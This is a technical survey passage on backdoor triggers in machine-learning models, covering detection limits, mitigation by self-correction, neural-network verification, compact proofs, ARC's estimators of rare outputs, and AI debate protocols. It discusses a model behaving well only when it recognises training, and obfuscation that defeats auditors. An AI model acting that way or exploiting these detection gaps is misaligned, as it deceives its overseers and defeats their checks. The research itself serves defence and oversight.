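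The limit on detectors looks just as bad. If the dimension is at least the number of weights, as the published bounds suggest, an attacker who may change the model's output on one input in 100 billion can prevent any detector from doing better than chance. The same service would receive such an input about once every 100 days.

These figures apply to the class of all functions the architecture can compute, and to an attacker who picks the worst function in that class and the worst distribution. If trained networks occupy a much simpler class, the relevant VC dimension is that of the simpler class. But this requires the altered network to belong to the simpler class too, and an attacker who edits weights directly has no obvious reason to stay within it.

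One version of the detector relies less on knowing the class. It draws one random function, strongly favouring functions close to the one received, and rejects the suspicious input if the two functions disagree on it. With a suitable starting distribution, its guarantee is the same up to a logarithmic factor. The defender can also measure the typical distance between such random functions and the received one, which bounds the error for that particular model without using the VC dimension. For a neural network, Christiano and colleagues suggest approximating the draw by adding random noise to the weights. The theorem does not cover this approximation, and it still requires a random trigger.

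### Detectors that run in reasonable time

The voting detector takes exponential time because of its prediction method. If some polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class from random examples, the defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions instead. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, provided ε is below one over some polynomial in the input length and 1/δ.

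A much faster detector exists for small decision trees and uniformly random inputs. It follows the suspicious input down the tree and counts the distinct bits tested along the way. For a tree with at most 1,000 leaves and a target confidence of 99%, it rejects the input if the path tests 17 or more bits. This is correct as long as the attacker changed fewer than one input in ten billion.

The proof compares the paths that the trigger follows in the original and altered trees. A path that tests k different bits ends in a leaf that a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs reach. The trees disagree on the trigger, and each leaf has a constant output, so they also disagree on every input that ends in the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. If both paths were short, these inputs would make up more than one in ten billion of all inputs, which the rules forbid. So at least one path must be long. A random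 input rarely follows a long path in the original tree, since the leaves at depth 17 or more together receive less than 1% of inputs. The long path is therefore almost certainly in the altered tree, where the detector can find it.

This detector runs the tree once, on the suspicious input alone, and examines how the tree produced its output. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic. Extending the idea to other programs is not straightforward. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a two-bit AND at exactly one input, the trigger. On random inputs, each of the formula's gates receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so a detector that looked for rarely used combinations would find nothing odd at the trigger. Rewriting the formula in another form exposes the trigger.

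For general circuits, no rewriting method can be both efficient and reliable if two widely held cryptographic assumptions are true. The assumptions are that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and that a strong form of program obfuscation exists. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, no polynomial-time detector does noticeably better than guessing on the class of all polynomial-size circuits, even if the attacker changes a single input.

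VC dimension does not capture this limit. Circuits with descriptions of up to a million bits have a VC dimension of at most a million. If the attacker changes one input out of 2¹⁰⁰, dε is below 10⁻²⁴, and the voting detector would win almost every time if anyone could run it, but the class is too rich for detection to be practical. Neural networks can simulate circuits with modest overhead, so the limit also applies to the class of all large networks. This is a worst-case result, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their example, though they find it plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense.

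Some classes of functions allow efficient detection of hidden triggers even though they cannot be learned efficiently. One example is a set of random functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. The attacker then cannot choose an altered function within ε of the original, so a detector that accepts everything succeeds. No algorithm can learn these functions from examples in polynomial time. The example is contrived, and Christiano and colleagues suggested a more natural candidate, the class of polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows only as the logarithm of the input length. These circuits cannot be learned efficiently if computing discrete cube roots, a number-theoretic problem, is hard, but the paper left open whether an efficient detector exists for them.

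This work was motivated by the worry that a model might learn to cooperate whenever it recognises that it is in training and to behave differently otherwise. The inputs on which it misbehaves would then act as triggers. Christiano and colleagues point out that the analogy is imperfect, because nothing makes those inputs random. They also doubt that relearning a model from its own outputs would help, since a similar learning process caused the problem. However, a developer has the training data and the history of the training run, which the defender in the game does not.

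### Removing a trigger without finding it

A defender who cannot recognise a trigger may still be able to avoid acting on it. Randomised smoothing, an established method, runs the model on many slightly noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. If 84% of the noisy copies get the same label, the returned label stays the same for every input within one standard deviation of the noise (Alam and Saalmann, *Backdoors in ML*, MIT lecture notes, 2026). This protects against sharp local changes in the model's output. An attacker who built the model can get around it by changing the output throughout a neighbourhood of the target, which barely affects average accuracy.

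Goldwasser and colleagues instead query the model far from the input of interest. Their defence combines the model's answers at random inputs, where an accurate model is mostly right, into an answer for the input of interest. The aim is for this answer to be essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied, so that a trigger has no effect.

The first construction assumes that inputs are uniformly random bit strings and that the ground truth is close to a Fourier-heavy function, meaning one whose non-zero Fourier coefficients all have size at least some τ. For yes-or-no labels, the model may be wrong on at most a fraction (τ/12)² of inputs. The defender runs the Goldreich–Levin bucket search on the model to list its large coefficients. An error rate that low can shift each coefficient by at most τ/3. The Fourier-heavy function's non-zero coefficients therefore have size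 at least 2τ/3 in the model, and all others have size at most τ/3, so every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list. The defender then discards the model and estimates the sizes of the listed coefficients from trusted labelled examples.

If the right answer is the majority of three of the input bits, τ is ½ and the model may err on at most 0.17% of inputs. The limit is much stricter when the right answer is a more complicated function. A decision tree of depth 10 may have coefficients as small as 1/512, and the permitted error rate is then one in 38 million. Confirming that rate by sampling takes over 100 million trusted examples. For 1,024-bit inputs, this is still far less work than running the standard low-degree learning algorithm, which would have to estimate more than 10²³ coefficients.

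The second construction is for numerical answers that are close to a linear function of n features, with inputs spread uniformly over a convex region. The method used for parities, which runs the model on a random point and on that point's difference from the target, fails here because the difference may fall outside the region. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two points on a line through the target, chosen so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the region. They fit a straight line to the model's two answers and take its value at the target. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad answers. The number of queries does not depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n.

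Small errors in the model grow when extrapolated to the target. In a ball with 100 dimensions, nearly all of the volume is close to the surface. If the target is the centre, the two points typically lie about 0.99 of the radius away from it but only 0.01 apart. Errors of $1 in opposite directions at the two points then produce an error of about $200 at the centre. The growth is generally proportional to the dimension n, and the theorem allows a factor of 20n. Guaranteeing every house valuation to within $10,000 from 100 features therefore requires both the model and some linear formula to be within $5 of the labels on almost all houses.

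The attacker can still decide where each valuation falls within the $10,000 band. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version of the defence uses trusted examples to estimate and subtract the resulting bias. Valuations are then right on average for every house, and errors grow by about n^0.9 instead of n.

For polynomials of degree d, the defender queries d+1 points on the line and fits a curve through them. The proof's constants allow errors to grow by a factor of up to 4(80nd²)^d. With n = 100 features, this is about four billion at degree 2 and over 10¹⁵ at degree 3. Better algebra could reduce these numbers, but exponential growth in the degree is unavoidable if the defence has to recover the true value. For example, let |x| be the distance from the centre of a unit ball in 10,000 dimensions. The constant 0 and the polynomial (1−|x|²)² differ by less than 1/10,000 on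 all but about 10⁻²² of the ball's volume, but they differ by 1 at the centre. A model that outputs 0 everywhere closely approximates both, so querying it cannot reveal which is the true function.

The trouble comes from working with real numbers. Alam and Saalmann describe the corresponding method in exact arithmetic modulo a prime, where errors do not grow. Even if a model of a degree-2 polynomial is wrong on one input in nine, each run of this method returns the exact answer with probability at least two thirds.

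### When the ground truth is not simple

Average accuracy is the only property of the model that matters to these defences, and the defender can check it with trusted examples before starting. The model's size, architecture and training make no difference. But the ground truth has to belong to the right family, on the right distribution of inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues treat this as prior knowledge. An efficient test may exist for some families, but in general the defender has to assume the condition holds, and the security guarantee fails if it doesn't.

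The opposite extreme from a linear rule is a ground truth with no structure, where the answer to one question has no bearing on the answer to any other. The defender then learns nothing about other inputs by querying the suspect model. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a defence using k trusted examples and q queries does no better than a learner given about 2(k+q) trusted examples and no model, so a defender with that many examples could discard the model and train a new one that is at least as good.

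If the truth is far from simple, the defender can notice, because the cleaned answers will do badly on trusted examples. A truth that is simple except in rare cases is more dangerous, because the defence then overrides correct answers from a model that has learned the exceptions, as self-correction does. If a linear formula gives the right dose of a drug for all but one patient in 100,000, a check on 1,000 labelled cases would have a 99% chance of showing no problem.

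The natural candidates are tasks that are randomly self-reducible, meaning that answers at random inputs determine the answer at a chosen one. Arithmetic and many calculations in cryptography have this property. Regression problems with a nearly linear answer may also have it, as may yes-or-no decisions that depend on a few known kinds of fact. Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether broader families occur in real data. It is hard to see how answers to random questions about law or medicine could be combined to answer a particular one. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way.

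The two lines of work make almost opposite choices about who controls what:

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be simple | The original and altered models | The ground truth |
| Who chooses the trigger | Chance | The attacker |
| Who chooses the distribution | The attacker | Nature |
| Access to the model | Full description | Inputs and outputs only |
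| Trusted labels | None | Used in some constructions |
| Result | A verdict on one input | A replacement answer or model |

The second setting is more realistic for a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from a supplier it distrusts, because the supplier can pick the trigger and the authority has past cases with known outcomes. But that setting requires the ground truth to be Fourier-heavy, and whether a filing is fraudulent is unlikely to be such a function of its contents. The first setting makes no assumption about the ground truth and would suit a model of known, limited complexity, such as a small decision tree.

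### Detection against mitigation

Removing a trigger's effect (mitigation) is not always harder than noticing the trigger (detection). Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compared the two when the defender trained the model honestly and the attacker controls only the inputs. They proved that, for classification, a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. This equivalence fails for generative tasks, where each input can have many correct outputs. They constructed a generative task in which the defender can answer correctly despite the attack but, under cryptographic assumptions, cannot detect it. The mitigation uses significantly fewer examples than the original training.

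*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a revised version of the work, distinguishes defenders who publish a fixed model from defenders who compute further after an input arrives. Again under cryptographic assumptions, there is a generative task on which every fixed model trained within a given compute limit can fail, while a defender who uses roughly the square root of that amount of compute after seeing the inputs withstands the attack. The task is artificial, and the successful defender does a separate computation instead of running the published model for longer, so the theorem provides little evidence about whether longer reasoning protects a language model.

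For classification, Gluch and colleagues prove that once one side has about the square of the other's resources, every learnable task has either an attack that fools all weaker defenders or a defence that withstands all weaker attackers. They left open whether the same is true of generative tasks. Their proof for classification needs each input to have a single right label, so that when two answers disagree, at least one must be wrong. The voting detector also treats a mismatch between its prediction and the model's output as evidence of an error. But two different summaries of a document can both be good, so when a model writes text, a mismatch may not be evidence of an error.

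## Proofs and estimates computed from a network's weights

A network's weights determine its output at every input, including inputs nobody has tried, so an auditor who reasons about the weights could in principle find a trigger that sampling would miss. Formal verification aims for the strongest result, a proof that a property holds at every input in some region. Compact proofs guarantee a lower bound on a model's average accuracy. The Alignment Research Center's estimators give only a good guess, but the group hopes to apply them to quantities far out of reach of proof, such as the probability of a catastrophic failure.

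### Formal verification

A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the condition holds throughout the region. The usual condition is local robustness, which requires the network to give a photograph the same label after any alteration that changes no pixel's brightness by more than, say, 1/255 of its range. Given enough time, a complete verifier returns either a proof or a counterexample, so it would find a trigger if the region contained one.

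Exact verification may take a lot of time. Most of this work concerns networks of ReLU neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) credits Katz and colleagues (2017) with the result that exact verification of these networks is NP-hard. This means that a fast algorithm for it would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm exists.

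One of those problems, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set made by turning such formulas into networks with a single hidden layer. One way to do this is to make each variable an input between 0 and 1 and each clause a neuron. The clause above becomes ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃), which is 1 if all three parts of the clause are false and 0 if any is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, and the second output adds these up. Proving that the first output never reaches 1 while the second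 is 0 then amounts to proving that the formula has no solution.

Practical verifiers approximate first and do exact work only where they must. Take a network with inputs a and b between −1 and 1 and output y = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b). Its true maximum is 2, and the task is to prove that y never exceeds 2.5. Each neuron outputs at most 2, which gives only y ≤ 4, because this calculation ignores that the two sums cannot both be large. A linear relaxation keeps track of the connection. When z lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 2)/2. Adding the lines for the two neurons cancels b and gives y ≤ a + 2 ≤ 3. That is better but still not enough, so the verifier branches:

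1. If a + b is negative, the first neuron outputs 0, and the line for the second gives y ≤ (a − b + 2)/2 ≤ 2. This case is finished.
2. If a + b is at least 0, the first neuron outputs exactly a + b, but the bound on y is still 3. The verifier splits this case again, on the sign of a − b.
3. If a − b is also at least 0, then y = 2a ≤ 2.
4. If a − b is negative, then y = a + b ≤ 2.

*PREMAP* (2024) explains that each split replaces a relaxed neuron with an exact linear function. Three final cases were enough here, but splitting k neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases.

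### Undecided neurons

In a smaller region, with a between 0.5 and 1 and b between −0.4 and 0.4, both sums are always positive, so the network computes y = 2a and the verifier has no neurons to split into on and off cases. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) calls a neuron stable if it stays on, or stays off, for all inputs in the region. The others are undecided. If the region is a single input, every neuron is stable. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) reports that in large networks the number of undecided neurons rises quickly as the region grows.

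Formal verification assumes that the network is simple in the sense of being close to linear within the region being checked, with few undecided neurons. The network's total size matters less than the number of undecided neurons. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) suggests that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them undecided, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all undecided.

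The 2026 competition fits this picture. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses linear relaxation with branching and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 properties in the main track. Its results on five of the test sets were:

| Networks | Weights | Properties | Average time allowed | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13 thousand | 186 | 2 minutes | 100% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes | 100% |
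| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68–76 thousand | 200 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |

The largest network has about 2,000 times as many weights as the transformers, yet its properties were easier to prove. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the designers of the last three test sets removed properties that a basic method could prove, and some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change. But transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are also hard to analyze because they multiply activations by one another. A ReLU network becomes linear once the state of every neuron is fixed, but no finite list of on-off states makes a transformer linear.

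VGG16 was also the largest network in the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A language model with 100 billion weights is over 700 times larger. The only language test set in 2026 used networks with about 4,000 weights that classify sentences, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof does not cover that step. Two tools settled all 1,080 properties in this test set, and 662 were false.

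Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that makes robustness easier to prove, then gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network labelled 83.5% of images correctly and was provably robust to changes of 2/255 on 66.0%. Ordinary training achieves over 95% accuracy on this dataset, so training for provability sacrifices some accuracy. A wider version was more accurate, at 85.4%, but provably robust on only 60.3%. It may still be just as robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. Allowing for these unresolved images, the true figure is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider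 one.

A network that computes a simple function can still be hard to verify. Suppose a neuron's sum z always lies between 0.5 and 2, so the neuron is stable and outputs z. The expression 1 + ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z) also equals z, but it contains two undecided neurons. A competition test set called Relusplitter uses this kind of rewriting to make networks harder to verify without changing what they compute. The two best tools still settled all 120 of its properties, while a deliberately basic one settled 43%. So evidence that trained networks compute simple functions would not be enough to show that verifiers can handle them.

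When the assumption fails, a sound verifier returns "unknown" or runs out of time, so the failure is visible. Failures caused by bugs may not be. Ladner and colleagues counted at least one incorrect answer from eight of the 13 tools in the main track, though some of these were only faulty counterexamples. One tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, far more than the winner. The organisers accept such a claim unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the designers of this test set had removed the images for which an attack found one. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other test sets. Its perfect score could be a real advance or a bug, and there is no way to tell which under the competition's rules. A longer-term plan is to make tools output proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding leaves another gap, because many verifiers reason about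 exact arithmetic, which computers do not use.

### Compact proofs

Verifiers usually check a region around one input, but auditors often want to know how accurate a model is overall. For a small enough model, running it on every input proves its overall accuracy, but the proof is very long. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied whether understanding a network's internal algorithm can shorten the proof.

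"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies small transformers trained, with 151 random seeds, to output the largest number in a short list. In the main version, the list has four numbers from 0 to 63, so an exhaustive check takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. The networks have one layer and one attention head, which sets how much weight each position in the list gets. They learn to put far more weight on larger numbers and to copy the number with the most weight. A proof can use this by fixing a few facts about the list, such as its largest number, and checking only the least favourable way to fill in the rest. This cuts the number of cases to the order of 64³, or 262,144.

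The team wrote 102 proof strategies that each compute a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, but the bounds loosened less when the proofs captured the network's mechanism more faithfully.

The shortest proofs gave loose guarantees because of the part of the network that the explanation left out. The attention head's scores form a 64-by-64 table. A table of very low rank captures the main pattern, which is that larger numbers score higher, but subtracting it leaves small entries that look random. A short proof can't check each of these entries, so it has to allow for the worst case, in which they all push in the wrong direction. The sum of 64 equal-sized errors with random signs is typically about 8 times the size of one error, but the worst case is 64 times, so the guarantee is too loose by a factor of about 8. After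 two such steps in a row, it can be too loose by a factor of 64. Gross and colleagues identify this compounding of structureless errors as a key challenge.

A compact proof gives a good bound only if the weights are close to a simple description at every step and the remainder is small even in the worst case. Otherwise the proof is still valid, but its bound is poor. If the proof guarantees only that a model is at least 20% accurate, an auditor can see that the method has failed.

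Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects. The researchers used their explanation to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time an exhaustive check takes. Earlier explanations of these networks gave no useful bound, which suggests that they had missed something important. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) treated the sum over a layer of ReLU neurons as an approximate integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under a curve.

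*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a finding about how a network processes one input and tries to certify it for all nearby inputs. On a transformer with 265,000 weights, each certificate took about 54 seconds. The guaranteed ranges for the outputs were 79.5% narrower than those from simple interval arithmetic, but they still had a width of 233. The method also runs on the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but the results are much looser. In the first layer it kept only 128 of 6,144 terms, and its certified results fell about 30 percentage points short of estimates from sampling. The paper attributes the gap to the discarded terms, not to a basic limit of the method.

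### Estimates without samples

A proof has to allow for the worst arrangement of random-looking errors. An estimator that assumes these errors mostly cancel will usually be much closer to the truth, but it gives no guarantee. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) builds such estimators. ARC conjectures, in its matching sampling principle, that for every network architecture and level of precision, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks with that architecture. ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is that an estimator must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles the behaviour it has examined.

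ARC illustrates the rule with a problem from number theory. Score each whole number up to 2³⁰ as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and estimate the average score. Suppose we work out the scores of 1,000 of these numbers and 520 are +1. A sampler would estimate the average as 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from zero, because there is no evident reason for either score to be more common, and corrects only for the 1,000 known scores. Its estimate is 40 divided by 2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. This is much more accurate, because the true average is close to zero. But if every number scored +1, the mechanistic estimate would be about 0.000001 when the true average was 1. The 1,000 known scores would reveal that mistake, but no sample of that size would reveal a mistake about an event that happens once in a billion inputs.

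Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, prove a case of the principle. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a stack of layers in which every neuron takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer before. Theirs have n neurons in each layer and independent random weights, and the inputs follow a normal distribution. The goal is to compute the average of each output:

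1. The distribution of the inputs is given. Each weighted sum in the first layer is therefore also normal, and its standard deviation s is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
2. The average output of a ReLU neuron with such a sum is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. This takes no samples.
3. The outputs of the first layer are no longer normal, and they are slightly dependent on one another. The algorithm summarises them with cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution.
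4. The algorithm updates the cumulants through each further layer, ignoring those above some order K, until it reaches the output.

The mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. For a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently strict error target, the best version needs about n times less computation than sampling. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

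The simplicity assumption is that a few low-order cumulants nearly determine the distribution of activations. Wide networks with random weights satisfy it on average. The theorem's error is an average over random draws of the weights, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any particular network, especially one that someone has chosen rather than drawn at random.

### Structure as advice

Training adjusts weights according to their effect on the outputs, which can create dependencies that a calculation for random weights leaves out. Wu and colleagues also used their estimator to train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because partly trained weights are no longer random. They suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, and expect that finding the structured part will require a record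 of the training run.

ARC calls a description of the structure "advice". Its example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight, so in principle a short program describes the network completely. But running that program means repeating the training run, so useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the last.

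The hope that such advice exists rests on the no-coincidence principle, the idea that any mathematical fact that looks wildly improbable has a reason behind it. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, 2025) turned this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which map 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings without sending two inputs to the same output. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. In a random circuit, each has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros, so one expects about 2ⁿ such cases. For n = 10 that is 1,024, and if the outputs were independent, the chance of finding none would be roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴.

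The conjecture is that some fast checking algorithm accepts every circuit that has no such case, when given the right, reasonably short piece of advice about the circuit, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. The advice need not prove that a circuit has no such case, because the checker may also accept some circuits that do. *Wide neural networks as a baseline for the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a version with random neural networks in place of circuits. UK AISI lists proving Neyman's conjecture among the problems it wants researchers to solve.

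Even if advice always exists, finding it may be infeasible. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be obfuscated so that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond its input-output behaviour. ARC concedes that if someone had obfuscated a network's weights in this way, analysing the finished weights would be infeasible in the worst case. It proposes watching training instead and recording each structure as it forms, before anything can hide it.

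This is still mostly a plan. According to the same overview of ARC's research, which its author presents as a personal view, the group doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice. The overview calls continued failure "a huge red flag". The plan would also be of little use to a tax authority that buys a finished model from a supplier it distrusts, since the supplier controls the record of training.

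The inputs are a separate problem, because no formula describes what people will ask a language model. ARC is willing to learn the distribution of inputs from samples because, in its view, training may have shaped the model to fool its overseers, but no such process shaped the data. This is reasonable for ordinary users' inputs, but an attacker can deliberately choose inputs that were missing from the samples.

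### Rare outputs

The group mainly uses these estimators to find the probability of events too rare to sample. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Hilton (2025) tested two approaches on small transformers. They estimated how often a model would rank a particular word fragment first, for fragments that come first between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. The first approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the fragment more likely, then corrects for oversampling them. The second, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs and fits a distribution to its internal activations or output scores. One version splits each activation into two parts and assumes they are independent, so every first part can be paired with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gives over four billion artificial combinations.

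Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. This is a mixed result for the larger programme, because importance sampling depends on a search that can get progressively closer to the bad inputs. Such a search has no guidance when the bad input is a secret string that works only if every character is right, because a partly correct string has no more effect than a completely wrong one.

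Wu and colleagues later obtained much stronger results on random MLPs using only the weights. They gave their estimator about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many samples, plain sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability being estimated drops below one in 5,695. The estimator's error stayed under 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried down to nearly one in 57 million.

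They could measure those errors only because they also ran each network on about 17 billion samples. Running that many samples through a language model would leave an auditor with less need of the estimator, but without them the auditor won't know when it is wrong. If the weights contain structure that the advice omits, the estimator still returns a small, precise-looking probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly objects that existing methods for estimating rare behaviour in neural networks don't guarantee accuracy, and aims to provide rigorous bounds for language models.

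## Theorems on debate between AI systems

Debate checks a model's answers without examining its weights. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human who could not have settled it alone decides which side won. The systems can be arbitrarily complicated, but the argument is assumed to be simple enough that a person can judge each small piece of it and the conclusion is not too sensitive to any one piece.

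*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI programmer whose changes are too long for anyone to review in full. A second AI, the critic, claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The programmer traces the function on that input, the critic disputes one step of the trace, and the dispute narrows until the judge only has to check which version of a library the company uses.

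In principle, the judge needs to read very little. In a debate about a computation made of a million two-input logic gates, one debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other gives the address of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the address, which takes 20 bits, and the gate's two inputs and output, which take three more. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that for any problem an efficient judge can settle through debate, the number of bits the judge must read grows at most logarithmically with the input length. Their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the second debater can always find an incorrect output if there is one.

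### Flaws that nobody can find

A real critic may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Quick tests show that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no factor between 1 and some number X, and none between X and RSA-2048. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. If the judge asks for support, the dishonest debater splits each range again.

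Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They doubted that the RSA example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard. They worried more about debates between people on physics questions. For every question they had been studying, they could apparently build a false argument that a judge could not tell from an honest one. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would support the wrong answer and has about an even chance of being true, then supports that subclaim in the same way, and so on. This produces many plausible claims, some of them false, and even the dishonest debater doesn't know which.

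If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, checking 100 of them at random misses the flaw 90% of the time. The judge then sees a long argument whose checked steps are all correct and an opponent who insists that it contains a mistake, which is also what the judge would see if the argument were honest. The honest physics arguments were fragile too. Two of them had around 30 steps when less than half of the argument had been written out, and the judge often had to be 99% confident about a single step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search at random or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it.

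An earlier protocol avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument. The AI programmer would then have to document how and why every piece of the code works, so narrowing the dispute would save much less work.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the narrowing but no longer ask the critic to find the flaw. One system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only states probabilities:

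1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the claim than before, the prover gains if it predicted the direction of the change and loses if it predicted the opposite.
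4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. After d levels, a human judges a claim small enough to check directly, and the verdict takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

The stakes rise in each round, so that catching the estimator in an error late in the debate outweighs any earlier losses.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can identify it. The estimator can treat each subclaim as equally likely to be the false one, which gives each a 90% probability of being true, and still rate the whole claim as false. The prover then finds no large error to bet on. Whichever subclaim it picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points, or by about one point if the prover splits that subclaim in the same way.

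The main theorem concerns equilibria in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then plays its best reply. If, for nearly all questions, the prover can answer every subclaim it raises and its arguments are stable, then it answers nearly all questions correctly in every such equilibrium.

### Stability

A step in an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being misjudged, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being misjudged, no matter how the errors are correlated.

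If a chain of 100 claims must all be true and each has a 1% chance of being misjudged, the chance of judging every claim correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, when the errors are independent. If the errors never coincide, one claim is certain to be misjudged, so ρ is 100. The result is different when a claim rests on a majority of five pieces of evidence, all of which support it, and each again has a 1% chance of being misjudged. At least three of the five judgments must be wrong to overturn the conclusion. The chance of this is about one in 100,000 with independent errors and 1.7% in the worst case, so ρ is only 5/3.

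The protocol needs stability because the estimator can use the same reply equally well against an obfuscated argument and a correct but delicate one. If all ten subclaims in the earlier example were true, the estimator could still say that one was false, and an honest prover could again show only a small error in each probability. The protocol cannot distinguish these cases, so it rejects both. Stability is therefore needed to accept true answers but not to reject false ones. The first preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

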